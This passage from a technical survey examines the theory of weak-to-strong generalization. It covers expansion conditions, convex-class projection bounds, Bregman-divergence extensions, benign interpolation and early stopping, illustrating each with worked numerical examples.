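This growth factor is not comparable with the $c$ of Theorem 4.1, and the proof runs in the opposite direction. Wei and colleagues start from a set of repeated mistakes and show that its correctly labelled neighbours have more probability than the set itself, so the penalty for copying the mistakes exceeds the benefit. Neither condition implies the other. For instance, in the first row of the earlier table the student can repeat four wrong labels without penalty, which their condition rules out unless it exempts sets of that size. Their training objective also depends on the growth factor, which must therefore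 be known before training starts. Theorem 4.1 applies to any student that is close enough to the teacher and robust enough, however it was trained.

### The guarantee needs both assumptions

Suppose the teacher labels every review of a horror film negative, and 20 of 100 positive reviews are of horror films. Neighbours are paraphrases, and a paraphrase of a horror review is still a horror review, so the 20 mislabelled reviews have no correctly labelled neighbours. A student that copies the teacher is fully robust and has zero misfit, so it meets every condition except expansion, and its gain is zero.

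To drop robustness instead, we can make all 100 positive reviews neighbours of one another. Any non-empty set then reaches all the others, so $c=1$. A student that copies the teacher still has zero misfit and zero gain, but it is not robust anywhere, because every review has neighbours that the student labels the opposite way. Without the robustness requirement, the formula in Theorem 4.1 would give this student an error of at most $-\alpha/2$, which is impossible. The word-count student that copied the film-review rule fails robustness in a similar way, since replacing one word in a paraphrase can reverse its answer.

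Both assumptions are therefore needed for the guarantee. The amount of expansion matters too. Suppose a student is right on 70 of 80 correctly labelled examples and 10 of 20 wrongly labelled ones. Suppose also that the examples it gets right are neighbours only of each other, as are those it gets wrong. The student is then fully robust, its misfit is 20%, and expansion for its set of right answers is $0.5/0.875=4/7$. Its error is 20%, the same as the supervisor's, so it has no gain. The sharper theorem's threshold of 4/7 is therefore exact in this case, and the higher threshold of 2/3 comes only from simplifying the formula.

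### A student can gain without expansion

In the four-input example, the teacher answers + + + −. Suppose the true answer is + everywhere and, under the natural measure of distance, no input is close to any other, so each is its own only neighbour. The teacher's mistake on D then has no correctly labelled neighbour, and expansion is zero. For a student that answers + everywhere, the best available bound on its error is misfit plus the teacher's error, which is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. But that student makes no mistakes, and restricting it to constant functions is enough for it to learn this answer. So expansion under a natural, fixed neighbourhood is not necessary for gain.

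*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) gives a condition for success in random-feature models that does not involve neighbours. In two of the regimes it covers, weak-to-strong generalization occurs if and only if certain higher-degree parts of the true function are negligible compared with the teacher's error. A complete answer for a particular model therefore need not refer to expansion. This is not a counterexample to the need for expansion, however, because the same models might also satisfy some form of it.

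In work on co-training, Balcan and colleagues call expansion "in some sense necessary", because if two classifiers are confident about the same examples, neither can give the other new labels. Their definition requires every pair of confident sets to expand, but they note in a footnote that co-training might still work if the exceptions were rare and never came up. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, describe all earlier analyses as giving only sufficient conditions, and use a graph to derive one that is both necessary and sufficient. Their result is for co-training, where two classifiers label examples for each other, so it does not settle which conditions are necessary for a student with a fixed teacher.

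### The choice of neighbours

Expansion depends on which inputs count as neighbours, so a defender of expansion could object that the four-input example uses the wrong ones. If all four inputs are neighbours, the constant student is fully robust and expansion is perfect. Theorem 4.1 permits this choice because it works with any symmetric neighbourhood, but that freedom also makes it possible to find expansion almost anywhere.

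The earlier student was right on 86 of 100 yes/no questions when its teacher was right on 80. For simplicity, we assume that the true answer is always yes. If we call two questions neighbours whenever the student gives them the same answer, the student is fully robust by definition. It was right on 74 of the 80 questions that the teacher got right and on 12 of the other 20, so expansion for its set of right answers is $0.6/0.925$, or about 0.65. The sharper bound is then 14%, exactly the student's error. The same construction works for any student that corrects at least one wrong label and keeps more correct labels than it corrects wrong ones. It doesn't explain why the student beats its teacher, because we need the student's score to calculate the expansion.

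The condition is therefore meaningful only if one chooses the neighbours before looking at the student's answers. Co-training does this by using the student's inputs to determine which examples are neighbours. Lang and colleagues use paraphrases, which should preserve the true label however the student labels them. They acknowledge that a Wei-style theorem that does not apply with paraphrases might apply with other neighbours.

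Even choosing the neighbourhoods in advance involves a trade-off. If every example is its own only neighbour, any student is robust but nothing expands. Larger neighbourhoods give more expansion but require the student to be consistent over more examples, and eventually they overlap with other classes. Wei and colleagues calculate this trade-off for Gaussian classes. With one radius, sets of up to half a class grow by a factor of at least 1.5, which is too little for their self-training theorem. Tripling the radius gives a factor of 6 for sets of up to 16% of a class, which is enough if the classes are far enough apart.

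There can also be reasons to expect expansion before anyone trains a student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) argues that a strong student can learn a hard pattern from examples that also contain an easy one, which leads to expansion and corrected labels. This is a claim about the data, so it could turn out to be false. If a student improved even though its answers changed from one paraphrase to the next, that would count against paraphrase robustness as the explanation. Hardly any result could count against an explanation that allows the neighbours to be chosen after the results are known.

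## Convex classes: the student as the nearest point to the teacher

In the four-input example, restricting the student to constant functions was enough for it to beat its teacher. Charikar and colleagues build a theory on such restrictions. They treat functions as points in space, where the squared distance between two functions is their average squared difference. Training finds the point in the student's class nearest to the teacher. If the class is convex and contains the true function, that point is closer to the true function than the teacher is, unless the student and teacher are the same function.

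### Theorem 1

The student has two parts. A representation, which pretraining has fixed, turns each input into a list of numbers, and a final function, or head, turns the list into a prediction. Training on weak labels changes only the head. As before, $w$ is the teacher, $s$ the student and $g$ the truth. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The available heads form a convex class, so any weighted average of two of them is also available.
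- One of the available heads reproduces the truth exactly (realizability).
- Both error and misfit are average squared differences.
- The student minimizes misfit exactly, over the whole distribution of inputs.

Then

$$E[(s-g)^2]\ \le\ E[(w-g)^2]-E[(w-s)^2],$$

so the gain is at least as large as the misfit.

The theorem assumes nothing about the teacher, which can have any representation and any head, and can make any pattern of mistakes. Unusually, one can calculate the bound without true labels, because misfit compares only the student and the teacher. Checking realizability does require true labels, because it is an assumption about the true function.

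### The proof

By the earlier identity, gain $=$ misfit $+\,2E[(w-s)(s-g)]$, so it is enough to show that the cross term cannot be negative.

Take a point a fraction $t$ of the way from the student to the truth, $s_t=s+t(g-s)$. The class contains both $s$ and $g$, so by convexity it also contains $s_t$. Training could therefore have chosen $s_t$, and since it chose the nearest point to the teacher, $s_t$ cannot be nearer than $s$:

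$$E[(w-s_t)^2]\ \ge\ E[(w-s)^2].$$

Now $w-s_t=(w-s)+t(s-g)$. Squaring this, averaging and cancelling the misfit on both sides leaves

$$2t\,E[(w-s)(s-g)]+t^2E[(s-g)^2]\ \ge\ 0.$$

Divide by $t$ and let $t$ shrink to zero. The second term vanishes, so $E[(w-s)(s-g)]\ge 0$, which proves the theorem.

If the cross term were negative, a small step from $s$ towards the truth would bring the student closer to the teacher, so $s$ would not be the nearest point. The proof needs convexity only along the line from the student to the truth.

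### A two-dimensional example

Suppose every predictor has the form $ax_1+bx_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared difference between two predictors is then the ordinary squared distance between their points $(a,b)$. The student's representation contains only $x_1$, so its class is the horizontal axis. The truth is $(1,0)$ and the teacher is $(1.2,\,0.5)$.

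The point on the axis nearest the teacher is $(1.2,\,0)$. The teacher's error is $0.2^2+0.5^2=0.29$ and the student's is $0.2^2=0.04$, so the gain is 0.25, which equals the misfit, $0.5^2$.

The student cannot represent the teacher's error on $x_2$, so it loses that error but keeps all of the error on $x_1$. A teacher at $(1.5,\,0.2)$ would be just as accurate, with an error of 0.29, but its student would end up at $(1.5,\,0)$ with an error of 0.25. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves more generally that a teacher's accuracy alone does not determine how good its student will be when the student's class is a linear subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. The student's error also depends on how much of the teacher's error lies inside the subspace.

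If the subspace also contains the truth, the gain equals the misfit. The student could then move away from the truth as well as towards it, so the argument in the proof works in both directions and the cross term must be zero. The gain can exceed the misfit if the class has a boundary. For example, if the student's weight on $x_1$ cannot exceed 1.1, the student is at $(1.1,\,0)$ and its error is 0.01. The gain is then 0.28 and the misfit is 0.26.

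The example also shows why the mirror-image argument does not apply to the theorem. Reflecting the truth about the midpoint between the student at $(1.2,\,0)$ and the teacher gives an alternative truth at $(1.4,\,0.5)$, under which the two models swap errors. Realizability excludes this alternative because it is not on the horizontal axis.

Charikar and colleagues describe misfit in this setting as always "in the correct direction". This is true on average, but not for every input. If we code + as 1 and − as 0 in the four-input example, the teacher's labels are 1, 1, 1, 0 and the truth is 1 everywhere. The student is the nearest constant, 0.75. It is worse than the teacher on A, B and C, where the teacher was right, but so much better on D that the average squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.0625.

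### Why a last linear layer is a convex class

People often adapt a pretrained network by training only its last linear layer. If the representation of input $x$ is $h(x)$, a linear head computes $a\cdot h(x)$ for some list of weights $a$. The average of two such heads is

$$\lambda\,a\cdot h(x)+(1-\lambda)\,a'\cdot h(x)=\big(\lambda a+(1-\lambda)a'\big)\cdot h(x),$$

which is another linear head with averaged weights. The class is therefore convex, however complicated $h$ is.

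This works only because both heads use the same representation. If training changes $h$ as well, the average of two possible students may not be a possible student. For example, a single unit that computes $\max(0,ax)$ can produce $\max(0,x)$ or $\max(0,-x)$, but not their average, $|x|/2$.

Linear heads also make the exact-minimization assumption easier to accept, because every local minimum of the squared error is then a global one. Realizability is a stronger assumption. Charikar and colleagues justify it by the quality of the student's pretraining. They compare the student to a multilingual person learning Italian, who can combine what they know from Spanish and French, while a monolingual person has less to combine. On this view, a model is "strong" if a simple head can recover the truth from its representation.

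### Theorem 2: limited data and an approximate truth

In practice, the student sees only a sample of weak labels, and its class may contain something close to the truth but not the truth itself. Theorem 2 allows for both. Let $\varepsilon$ be the squared distance from the truth to the nearest function in the class, and let $\hat s$ be the student that minimizes misfit on $n$ independent examples. If all the functions have bounded values, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

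$$\begin{aligned}E[(\hat s-g)^2]\ \le\ {}&E[(w-g)^2]-E[(w-\hat s)^2]\\&+O(\sqrt{\varepsilon})+O\!\left(\Big(\tfrac{C}{n}\Big)^{1/4}\right)+O\!\left(\Big(\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1/4}\right),\end{aligned}$$

where $C$ measures the complexity of the class and $O(\cdot)$ hides constant factors.

The $\sqrt\varepsilon$ term appears because the class doesn't contain the truth. The projection argument now bounds the student's distance from the best function in the class, and the distance from that function to the truth must be added. Suppose the student's squared distance from the best function is 0.04, and that function's squared distance from the truth is 0.01. The distances themselves are 0.2 and 0.1, so the student could be as far as 0.3 from the truth. Its squared error would then be 0.09, rather than the 0.05 given by adding the squared distances. The extra 0.04 is twice the product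 of the two distances, so it is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

The $C/n$ term arises because the best student on the sample may not be the best on the whole distribution. A more complex class has more ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. The squared distance between the two students is of order $\sqrt{C/n}$, so the distance itself is of order $(C/n)^{1/4}$. Halving this term therefore takes 16 times as many weak labels.

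The last term accounts for the risk of an unrepresentative sample. It grows slowly as the required certainty increases. Cutting the allowed chance of failure from 5% to 0.1% raises it by about 23%.

Theorem 2 guarantees a gain only if the misfit exceeds the sum of the three extra terms. Because the constants are hidden, we cannot calculate from the formula alone how much misfit is enough.

### Cross-entropy and the direction of the divergence

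Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the projection argument to all Bregman divergences. Each one comes from a strictly convex function $\varphi$:

$$D(x,y)=\varphi(x)-\varphi(y)-\nabla\varphi(y)\cdot(x-y).$$

This is the height of $\varphi$ at $x$ above the tangent drawn at $y$. Taking $\varphi(x)=x^2$ gives $(x-y)^2$. Taking $\varphi$ to be negative entropy gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a yes/no question is

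$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The cross-entropy of predictions $q$ against true probabilities $p$ is this divergence plus a term that depends only on $p$. When we subtract the student's cross-entropy from the teacher's, that term cancels, so a gain in KL divergence is an equal gain in cross-entropy.

The order of the arguments matters, because $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ usually differ. Mulgund and Pabbaraju prove that if the class is convex and contains the truth, and the student minimizes $E[\mathrm{KL}(s\|w)]$, then

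$$E[\mathrm{KL}(g\|s)]\ \le\ E[\mathrm{KL}(g\|w)]-E[\mathrm{KL}(s\|w)].$$

A student that comes close to the minimum satisfies the same inequality with a small error term. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) independently proves a matching result for classification. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a regression version, which rescales each model's outputs to form a probability distribution over the inputs.

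In all three papers, the student's prediction comes first in the training objective. Ordinary cross-entropy training puts the label first and minimizes $E[\mathrm{KL}(w\|s)]$. The reversed order suits the proof because of the identity

$$D(g,w)=D(g,s)+D(s,w)+(g-s)\cdot\big(\nabla\varphi(s)-\nabla\varphi(w)\big).$$

If we replace $g$ by the nearby point $s_t$, the last term shrinks in proportion to $t$ and $D(s_t,s)$ in proportion to $t^2$, so the earlier reasoning still works. If we swap the arguments of $D$, the truth appears inside $\nabla\varphi$, which is a logarithm for KL divergence. A small step towards the truth then does not determine the sign of the term for the whole step. Yao and colleagues get a bound for that order only by adding an assumption about how the truth, student and teacher are related, and they say this assumption may not hold.

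A small example shows what changes. There are two equally likely inputs, and the true probability of "yes" is the same for both. The teacher gives 1% for one input and 19% for the other. The student must give both the same probability, so its class is convex and contains the truth. The gains below are reductions in average cross-entropy, using natural logarithms:

| Training objective | Student's answer | Misfit | Gain if truth is 1% | Gain if truth is 19% |
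|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $\mathrm{KL}(w\|s)$ | 10% | 0.054 | 0.013 | 0.162 |
| Reversed, $\mathrm{KL}(s\|w)$ | 4.6% | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

The reversed student's gain equals its misfit under both truths. The ordinary student's gain can be much smaller than its misfit, so the misfit bound fails for ordinary training. But the ordinary student is better when the truth is 19%. Reversing the objective therefore makes the bound hold but doesn't always produce a better model.

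The ordinary student gains under both truths, and this is no accident. Suppose all the predicted probabilities are positive, and let $i$ run over the possible answers. Because the ordinary student minimizes $E[\mathrm{KL}(w\|s)]$, a small step towards the truth cannot reduce that objective, which implies $E[\sum_i g_iw_i/s_i]\le 1$. The logarithm is concave, so

$$E\Big[\sum_i g_i\log\frac{w_i}{s_i}\Big]\ \le\ \log E\Big[\sum_i g_i\frac{w_i}{s_i}\Big]\ \le\ 0.$$

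The left-hand side is the student's cross-entropy minus the teacher's. Therefore, if the class is convex and contains the truth, ordinary training never makes the student worse than its teacher, and it makes the student strictly better if the two differ. The reversed direction is needed to guarantee that the gain is at least as large as the misfit, but the student can improve without it.

Convexity is harder to satisfy in classification. A linear head for a yes/no question usually feeds into a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If one such head switches from "no" to "yes" near $x=0$ and another near $x=10$, their average rises in two steps, which no single head can do. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of $k$ heads, which adds an error term of order $1/\sqrt k$ to the bound.

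They also warn that a lower loss need not mean more correct answers. Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 60% on four equally likely inputs, and the teacher gives 52% on three of them and 4% on the fourth. The teacher then assigns the higher probability to the likelier answer on three of the four inputs. A student that must give the same probability on every input gives 40% under squared error or ordinary cross-entropy, and 32% under the reversed objective. Its loss is lower than the teacher's in each case, but it assigns the higher probability to the less likely answer on every input.

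### When the class contains the teacher

If the student's class contains the teacher, the nearest point to the teacher is the teacher itself. As Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out, the student then copies it exactly, so the misfit and the guaranteed gain are both zero.

In the two-dimensional example, giving the student access to $x_2$ is enough to cause this. Its class becomes the whole plane, which still contains the truth, but the student moves from $(1.2,\,0)$ to $(1.2,\,0.5)$ and its error rises from 0.04 to 0.29. More generally, enlarging the class cannot increase the smallest achievable misfit. With linear heads that can already express the truth, gain equals misfit, so extra features cannot increase the gain.

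The student's representation therefore has to be able to express the truth but not all of the teacher's errors. A larger class may come closer to the truth, which would shrink the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ term in Theorem 2, but it may also come closer to the teacher. When the class contains the teacher, the student can beat the teacher only if training stops before reaching the nearest point or uses a sample that does not uniquely determine the teacher.

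## Learning rules: interpolation and early stopping

A student that can represent its teacher exactly can still beat it if the training rule fits some directions in the data more readily than others. A direction is a feature or a weighted sum of features, and the rules discussed here favour directions in which the inputs vary a lot. If the truth lies in those directions and most of the teacher's error lies elsewhere, the student learns more of the truth than of the error.

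This argument has two versions. Wu and Sahai let the student fit every weak label exactly, including the wrong ones. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, stop training the student before it fits the wrong labels.

### Features at two variance levels

Wu and Sahai study yes/no questions whose inputs consist of Gaussian features. A few favoured features have a high variance, and a very large number of others have a low one. Everything scales with $n$, the number of true labels that the teacher trains on, and three exponents describe each model:

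- The model has $n^p$ features, with $p>1$, so features outnumber true labels.
- Of these, $n^r$ are favoured, with $r<1$.
- The exponent $q$ sets how strongly they are favoured. Their variance is about $n^{p-q-r}$, so a smaller $q$ means a higher variance. The other features have a variance of about 1.

The teacher's favoured features are a subset of the student's favoured features, and its other features are a subset of the student's others, though the variances differ. A linear student can therefore reproduce any linear teacher. The true label is the sign of a single feature, which both models favour. The teacher trains on $n$ true labels, then labels $n^u$ new inputs, with $u>1$, and the student trains on these newly labelled inputs.

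As an example, let the student have $(p,q,r)=(2,\,0.8,\,0.5)$ and the teacher $(1.8,\,1.1,\,0.4)$. With $n=10{,}000$, the models look like this:

| | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Features | $n^{2}$ = 100 million | $n^{1.8}$ ≈ 16 million |
| Favoured features | $n^{0.5}$ = 100 | $n^{0.4}$ ≈ 40 |
| Variance of favoured features | $n^{0.7}$ ≈ 630 | $n^{0.3}$ ≈ 16 |
| Variance of other features | about 1 | about 1 |

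### Why fitting wrong labels can be harmless

Both models use minimum-norm interpolation. The labels are coded as +1 and −1, and each model uses the weight vector with the smallest sum of squared weights among the many that reproduce every label exactly. Gradient descent from zero weights converges to the same vector.

A preference for small weights amounts to a preference for high-variance features. If a feature has a typical size of 10, a weight of 0.1 moves a prediction by about 1 and adds only 0.01 to the sum of squared weights. A feature of typical size 1 needs a weight of 1 to have the same effect, which adds 1 to the sum.

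The student therefore fits what the labels have in common mainly with the favoured features. It still has to fit every label, including the wrong ones, and does so with tiny weights on millions of low-variance features. This overfitting is called benign because those features take new values on a new input, and their contributions mostly cancel.

It also means that a student can fit the teacher's labels on every training input and still disagree with the teacher on new inputs. In the case Wu and Sahai care about most, the teacher is wrong on nearly half of all new inputs and the student on almost none. The misfit over the whole distribution is then close to 50%, and the student is right in nearly every disagreement.

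### Survival and contamination

The student answers according to the sign of a score. On a new input, this score has the form

$$\text{survival}\times x_*+\text{contamination}\times g,$$

where $x_*$ is a standard Gaussian variable whose sign is the true label, and $g$ is an independent standard Gaussian variable. Survival measures how much of the true signal has come through both rounds of training, and contamination measures everything else that came with it. The student's accuracy depends only on their ratio:

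$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\left(\frac{\text{survival}}{\text{contamination}}\right).$$

A ratio of 0.1 gives an accuracy of 53%, a ratio of 1 gives 75% and a ratio of 10 gives 97%.

A rough calculation shows how the ratio depends on the weak labels. With so many features, any two training inputs are nearly perpendicular, and the minimum-norm weights come out close to

$$\frac1d\sum_j y_j x_j,$$

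where $d$ is the number of features, $x_j$ is a training input and $y_j$ is its weak label. In effect, the student adds up the training inputs, with a minus sign for those labelled −1. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the teacher's score and $x_*$. Over $m=n^u$ weak labels, the true feature builds up a total proportional to $\rho m$, while a feature unrelated to the labels only reaches about $\sqrt m$, because its terms have random signs.

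In the example, survival is then about $\rho\,n^{u-1.3}$. Contamination comes mostly from the low-variance features and is about $n^{u/2-1}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{\text{survival}}{\text{contamination}}\approx\rho\,n^{u/2-0.3}.$$

So a teacher barely better than guessing can still be useful if there are enough weak labels to make up for a small $\rho$. With true labels, $\rho$ is 1, and any number of labels above $n^{0.6}$ would be enough.

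### Wu and Sahai's Theorems 3.2 and 3.3

Write $\tau=p+1-2(q+r)$ for the student, and mark the teacher's exponents with a $w$. Theorem 3.2 assumes the setting above, with $q+r>u$, $q_w+r_w>1$ and

$$u<\frac{p+1+q+r-(q_w+r_w)}{2}.$$

As $n$ grows, according to the theorem, the student's error tends to 0 if

$$u>q_w+r_w-\min(1-r,\ \tau),$$

and to 1/2 if $u$ is below that threshold.

Theorem 3.3 adds the condition $p_w+1<2(q_w+r_w)$, under which the teacher's error tends to 1/2. A student trained on a suitable number of the teacher's labels still approaches perfect accuracy, even though it could have represented the teacher exactly. Such a number exists whenever $p+1>q+r+q_w+r_w$. For some exponents, the student succeeds on weak labels but would do no better than chance if trained on the teacher's own $n$ true labels.

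In the example, $\tau=3-2.6=0.4$, so the threshold is $1.5-0.4=1.1$. The two upper limits on $u$ are 1.3 and 1.4, so the theorem covers values up to 1.3. The teacher's condition holds, since 2.8 is less than 3. By the theorem, the student fails at $u=1.05$, meaning that its accuracy tends to 50%, as the teacher's does, and succeeds at $u=1.2$. With $n=10{,}000$, these values of $u$ correspond to about 16,000 and 63,000 weak labels.

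These results all concern the limit of very large $n$. By the theorem's calculation, the ratio at $u=1.2$ grows only as $n^{0.05}$, which (again ignoring constants) does not reach 10 until $n=10^{20}$. In simulations with $n=50$, Wu and Sahai saw accuracy rise gradually, without a jump, as the number of weak labels increased.

### A problem with the failure threshold

The claim that the student fails at $u=1.05$ is doubtful. It depends on $\rho$, which the proof puts at about $n^{-0.25}$ in the example. But the rough calculation that gave the student's ratio, applied to the teacher, gives a survival of about $n^{-0.5}$ and a contamination of about $n^{-0.4}$, so $\rho$ should be about $n^{-0.1}$.

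The difference seems to come from a missing factor. The proof takes the teacher's direction from its weights alone, whereas the teacher's labels depend on each weight multiplied by the value of its feature. In the example, the true feature has a typical size of $n^{0.15}$ in the teacher's representation, and including it turns $n^{-0.25}$ into $n^{-0.1}$. The student's ratio changes as follows:

| Weak labels | Ratio with $\rho=n^{-0.25}$ | Ratio with $\rho=n^{-0.1}$ |
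|---|---|---|
| $n^{1.05}$ | $n^{-0.025}$ (fails) | $n^{0.125}$ (succeeds) |
| $n^{1.2}$ | $n^{0.05}$ (succeeds) | $n^{0.2}$ (succeeds) |

The threshold drops from 1.1 to 0.8, so the student also succeeds at $u=1.05$. The positive half of the theorem still holds, because a teacher with more signal only makes success easier. The negative half needs a lower threshold. So does Wu and Sahai's remark that a model cannot improve on itself in this way when teacher and student have the same features, because it relies on the same step.

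### What the assumptions do

The assumption on label directions requires the true labels to be determined by a weighted sum of the favoured features, with no contribution from the low-variance features. Wu and Sahai state it more narrowly, requiring the labels to be determined by a single favoured feature. But all favoured features have the same variance, so a change of coordinates can turn any weighted sum of them into a single favoured feature.

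A student can beat its teacher even if the label direction only partly lines up with the directions of highest variance, but it needs full alignment for perfect accuracy. Suppose the truth is the sign of the sum of a high-variance feature and a low-variance one, each rescaled to variance 1. If the student learns the high-variance feature perfectly and the other not at all, its score has a correlation of $1/\sqrt2$ with the sum, and its accuracy is 75%, much better than a teacher that guesses. Wu and Sahai likewise expect real models to move between different constant levels of error, because real label directions rarely line up with the directions of highest variance.

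The number of weak labels needs a lower limit because with too few, the signal does not rise above the contamination. The upper limit $u<q+r$ keeps the problem hard, because with more inputs the student could find the favoured directions without labels. The other upper limit is there for technical reasons, though Wu and Sahai believe it is roughly right. Far above both upper limits, once weak labels outnumber features, they expect the student to imitate the teacher.

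Their simulations also included a cruder student that averages the inputs that share a label, which approximates the first few steps of gradient descent. At $n=50$, it did considerably better than the student that fitted every label.

### Early stopping: each direction at its own speed

Medvedev and colleagues analyse two-layer networks in which the first layer computes random features and training changes only the weights on those features. The teacher has few features and the student has very many (infinitely many in most of the analysis). The teacher learns from unlimited true data, so its only error is that its features cannot express the true function exactly. The student has unlimited labels from the teacher and trains by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

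The student's features determine a set of independent directions, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$ that measures how strongly the features vary along it. Let $b$ be the student's coefficient in one of these directions and $b_w$ the teacher's. Training closes the distance between them at a rate proportional to $\lambda$:

$$\frac{db}{dt}=-\lambda\,(b-b_w).$$

Starting from zero, the student's coefficient at time $t$ is

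$$b=\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)b_w.$$

The factor is close to 0 when $\lambda t$ is small and close to 1 when it is large. If training stops at the right time, the student has copied the teacher almost completely in the fast directions and hardly at all in the slow ones.

Suppose there are two directions, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and the truth is $(1,0)$. The teacher has a single random feature, which points along $(3,1)$, so its best fit is $(0.9,\,0.3)$, with a squared error of $0.1^2+0.3^2=0.10$. At $t=5$, the two factors are 0.993 and 0.049, so the student is at about $(0.894,\,0.015)$, with a squared error of 0.011.

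Now let the truth be $(0,1)$ and the teacher's feature point along $(1,3)$. The teacher ends up at $(0.3,\,0.9)$, again with an error of 0.10. The student learns by the same rule and stops at the same time, but it is now at about $(0.298,\,0.044)$. It has kept the teacher's mistake and dropped the truth, so its error is 1.00. Other stopping times give these errors:

| Training time | Error if truth is in the fast direction | Error if truth is in the slow direction |
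|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When the truth lies in the slow direction, no stopping time brings the student's error below the teacher's. The student does best by training until it has copied the teacher.

In the first case, early stopping has nearly the same effect as restricting the student to the fast direction. The point in that direction nearest to the teacher is $(0.9,\,0)$, with an error of 0.01. Charikar and colleagues' result requires a student class that cannot represent most of the teacher's error. Here the class can represent all of it, but early stopping keeps the student from fitting most of it.

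### Conditions on the truth and the eigenvalues

Medvedev and colleagues turn this into a general bound, for which they number the directions from fastest to slowest. The truth must lie entirely in the first $K$ directions, all with positive eigenvalues, and the teacher's features must between them cover those $K$ directions. The teacher must also be the best possible one for its features. Then, for any stopping time $T$ and any $S\ge K$,

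$$\text{student's error}\ \le\ \big(1-(1-\lambda_{S+1}^2T^2)\,\kappa_S\big)\times\text{teacher's error}+\frac{e^{-\lambda_KT}}{2-e^{-\lambda_KT}}\,\|g\|^2,$$

where $\|g\|^2$ is the average squared value of the true function. The quantity $\kappa_S$ depends on the features of both models, and at least that share of the teacher's error lies beyond direction $S$, where the student can avoid it.

In the first worked case, $K=S=1$ and $\kappa_S=0.9$, because 0.09 of the teacher's 0.10 error lies in the slow direction. The bound is 0.0136, not far above the actual value of 0.0115.

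The stopping time $T$ affects the two terms in opposite ways. The last term is the error from stopping before the student has learned the truth, and it is small only if $\lambda_KT$ is large. The first term is small only if $\lambda_{S+1}T$ is small, because otherwise the student will have begun to learn the teacher's error. Both conditions can hold only if $\lambda_{S+1}$ is much smaller than $\lambda_K$. The bound therefore requires the eigenvalues to drop sharply somewhere after the directions that contain the truth, and most of the teacher's error to lie beyond the drop.

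### How much the early-stopped student gains

A teacher with few random features tends to make errors of this kind. Each of its features mixes many directions, so it cannot use the directions relevant to the truth without also picking up some irrelevant ones. The student has so many features that the mixing averages out, so it can learn each direction separately. Medvedev and colleagues prove that the gain is large in two models.

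Their Theorem 3.2 concerns linear networks. The first $k$ input coordinates have variance 1 and contain the whole truth. The remaining $d-k$ have variance $(d-k)^{-2/3}$, and the teacher has $(d-k)^{2/3}$ features. With 1,000 low-variance coordinates, for instance, their variance is 0.01 and the teacher has 100 features. If the student stops at a time proportional to the logarithm of the number of teacher features, then with probability at least 0.99,

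$$\text{student's error}\ \le\ \tilde O\big(k\times(\text{teacher's error})^2\big),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. Errors here are relative to always predicting zero, which has an error of 1. In simulations with $k=1$, the student's error was about $1.12$ times the teacher's error to the power 2.03, so a teacher with an error of 0.09 would have a student with an error of about 0.008.

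Theorem 3.1 covers networks of ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$. The inputs lie on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the truth is an even polynomial of degree at most $k$, possibly with a linear function added. This restriction suits the units, because $\max(0,z)$ is the sum of $z/2$ and $|z|/2$, a linear and an even function. The fast directions are the polynomials of low degree. If the teacher has $M$ units, where $M$ is at least of order $d^{2k}$, and the student stops at a suitable time, then with probability at least $1-3/M$,

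$$\frac{\text{student's error}}{\text{teacher's error}}\ \le\ O\left(\frac{\log^2M+\log^2(\text{teacher's error})}{\sqrt M}\right),$$

where the hidden constant depends on $d$ and $k$. The ratio tends to zero as the teacher grows. For $d$ above 200, the student's error is also at most about the teacher's to the power 1.49, but this part assumes that the network's features affect the errors as Gaussian ones would. That assumption has held up well in experiments, though nobody has proved it for this case.

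For 32 input dimensions and a quadratic target function, $d^{2k}$ is about a million. Medvedev and colleagues ran experiments with 32 dimensions and a linear target function, using teachers with only 16 to 256 units, and the students still clearly outperformed their teachers. The fitted exponent was 1.85, better than the theorem guarantees. With continued training, the advantage shrank and the students ended up with their teachers' errors.

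These fits use the best stopping time for each teacher, which one can find only by measuring the true error. The theorems have a similar problem, because the right stopping time depends on which of the student's eigendirections contain the true function. Someone with only weak labels can compute the student's eigenvalues from the inputs, but would have to guess which directions those are.

### Ridge regression: correcting the teacher's training

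Ridge regression adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights. With plenty of data, it multiplies the teacher's coefficient in a direction with variance $\lambda$ by $\lambda/(\lambda+\text{penalty})$, so it favours the same directions as early stopping. In the first worked case, a penalty of 0.1 gives factors of 0.91 and 0.09 and reduces the error from 0.10 to 0.034.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, find a gain from ridge regression even when the inputs vary equally in all directions and the rule has none to favour. In their setting, the teacher learns from noisy true labels and has a ridge penalty of its own, and the number of features grows in proportion to the numbers of true and weak labels. If the truth has a squared length of 1, the best penalty for the teacher is

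$$\text{noise variance}\times\frac{\text{number of features}}{\text{number of true labels}},$$

for example 0.25 with a noise variance of 1, 500 features and 2,000 labels.

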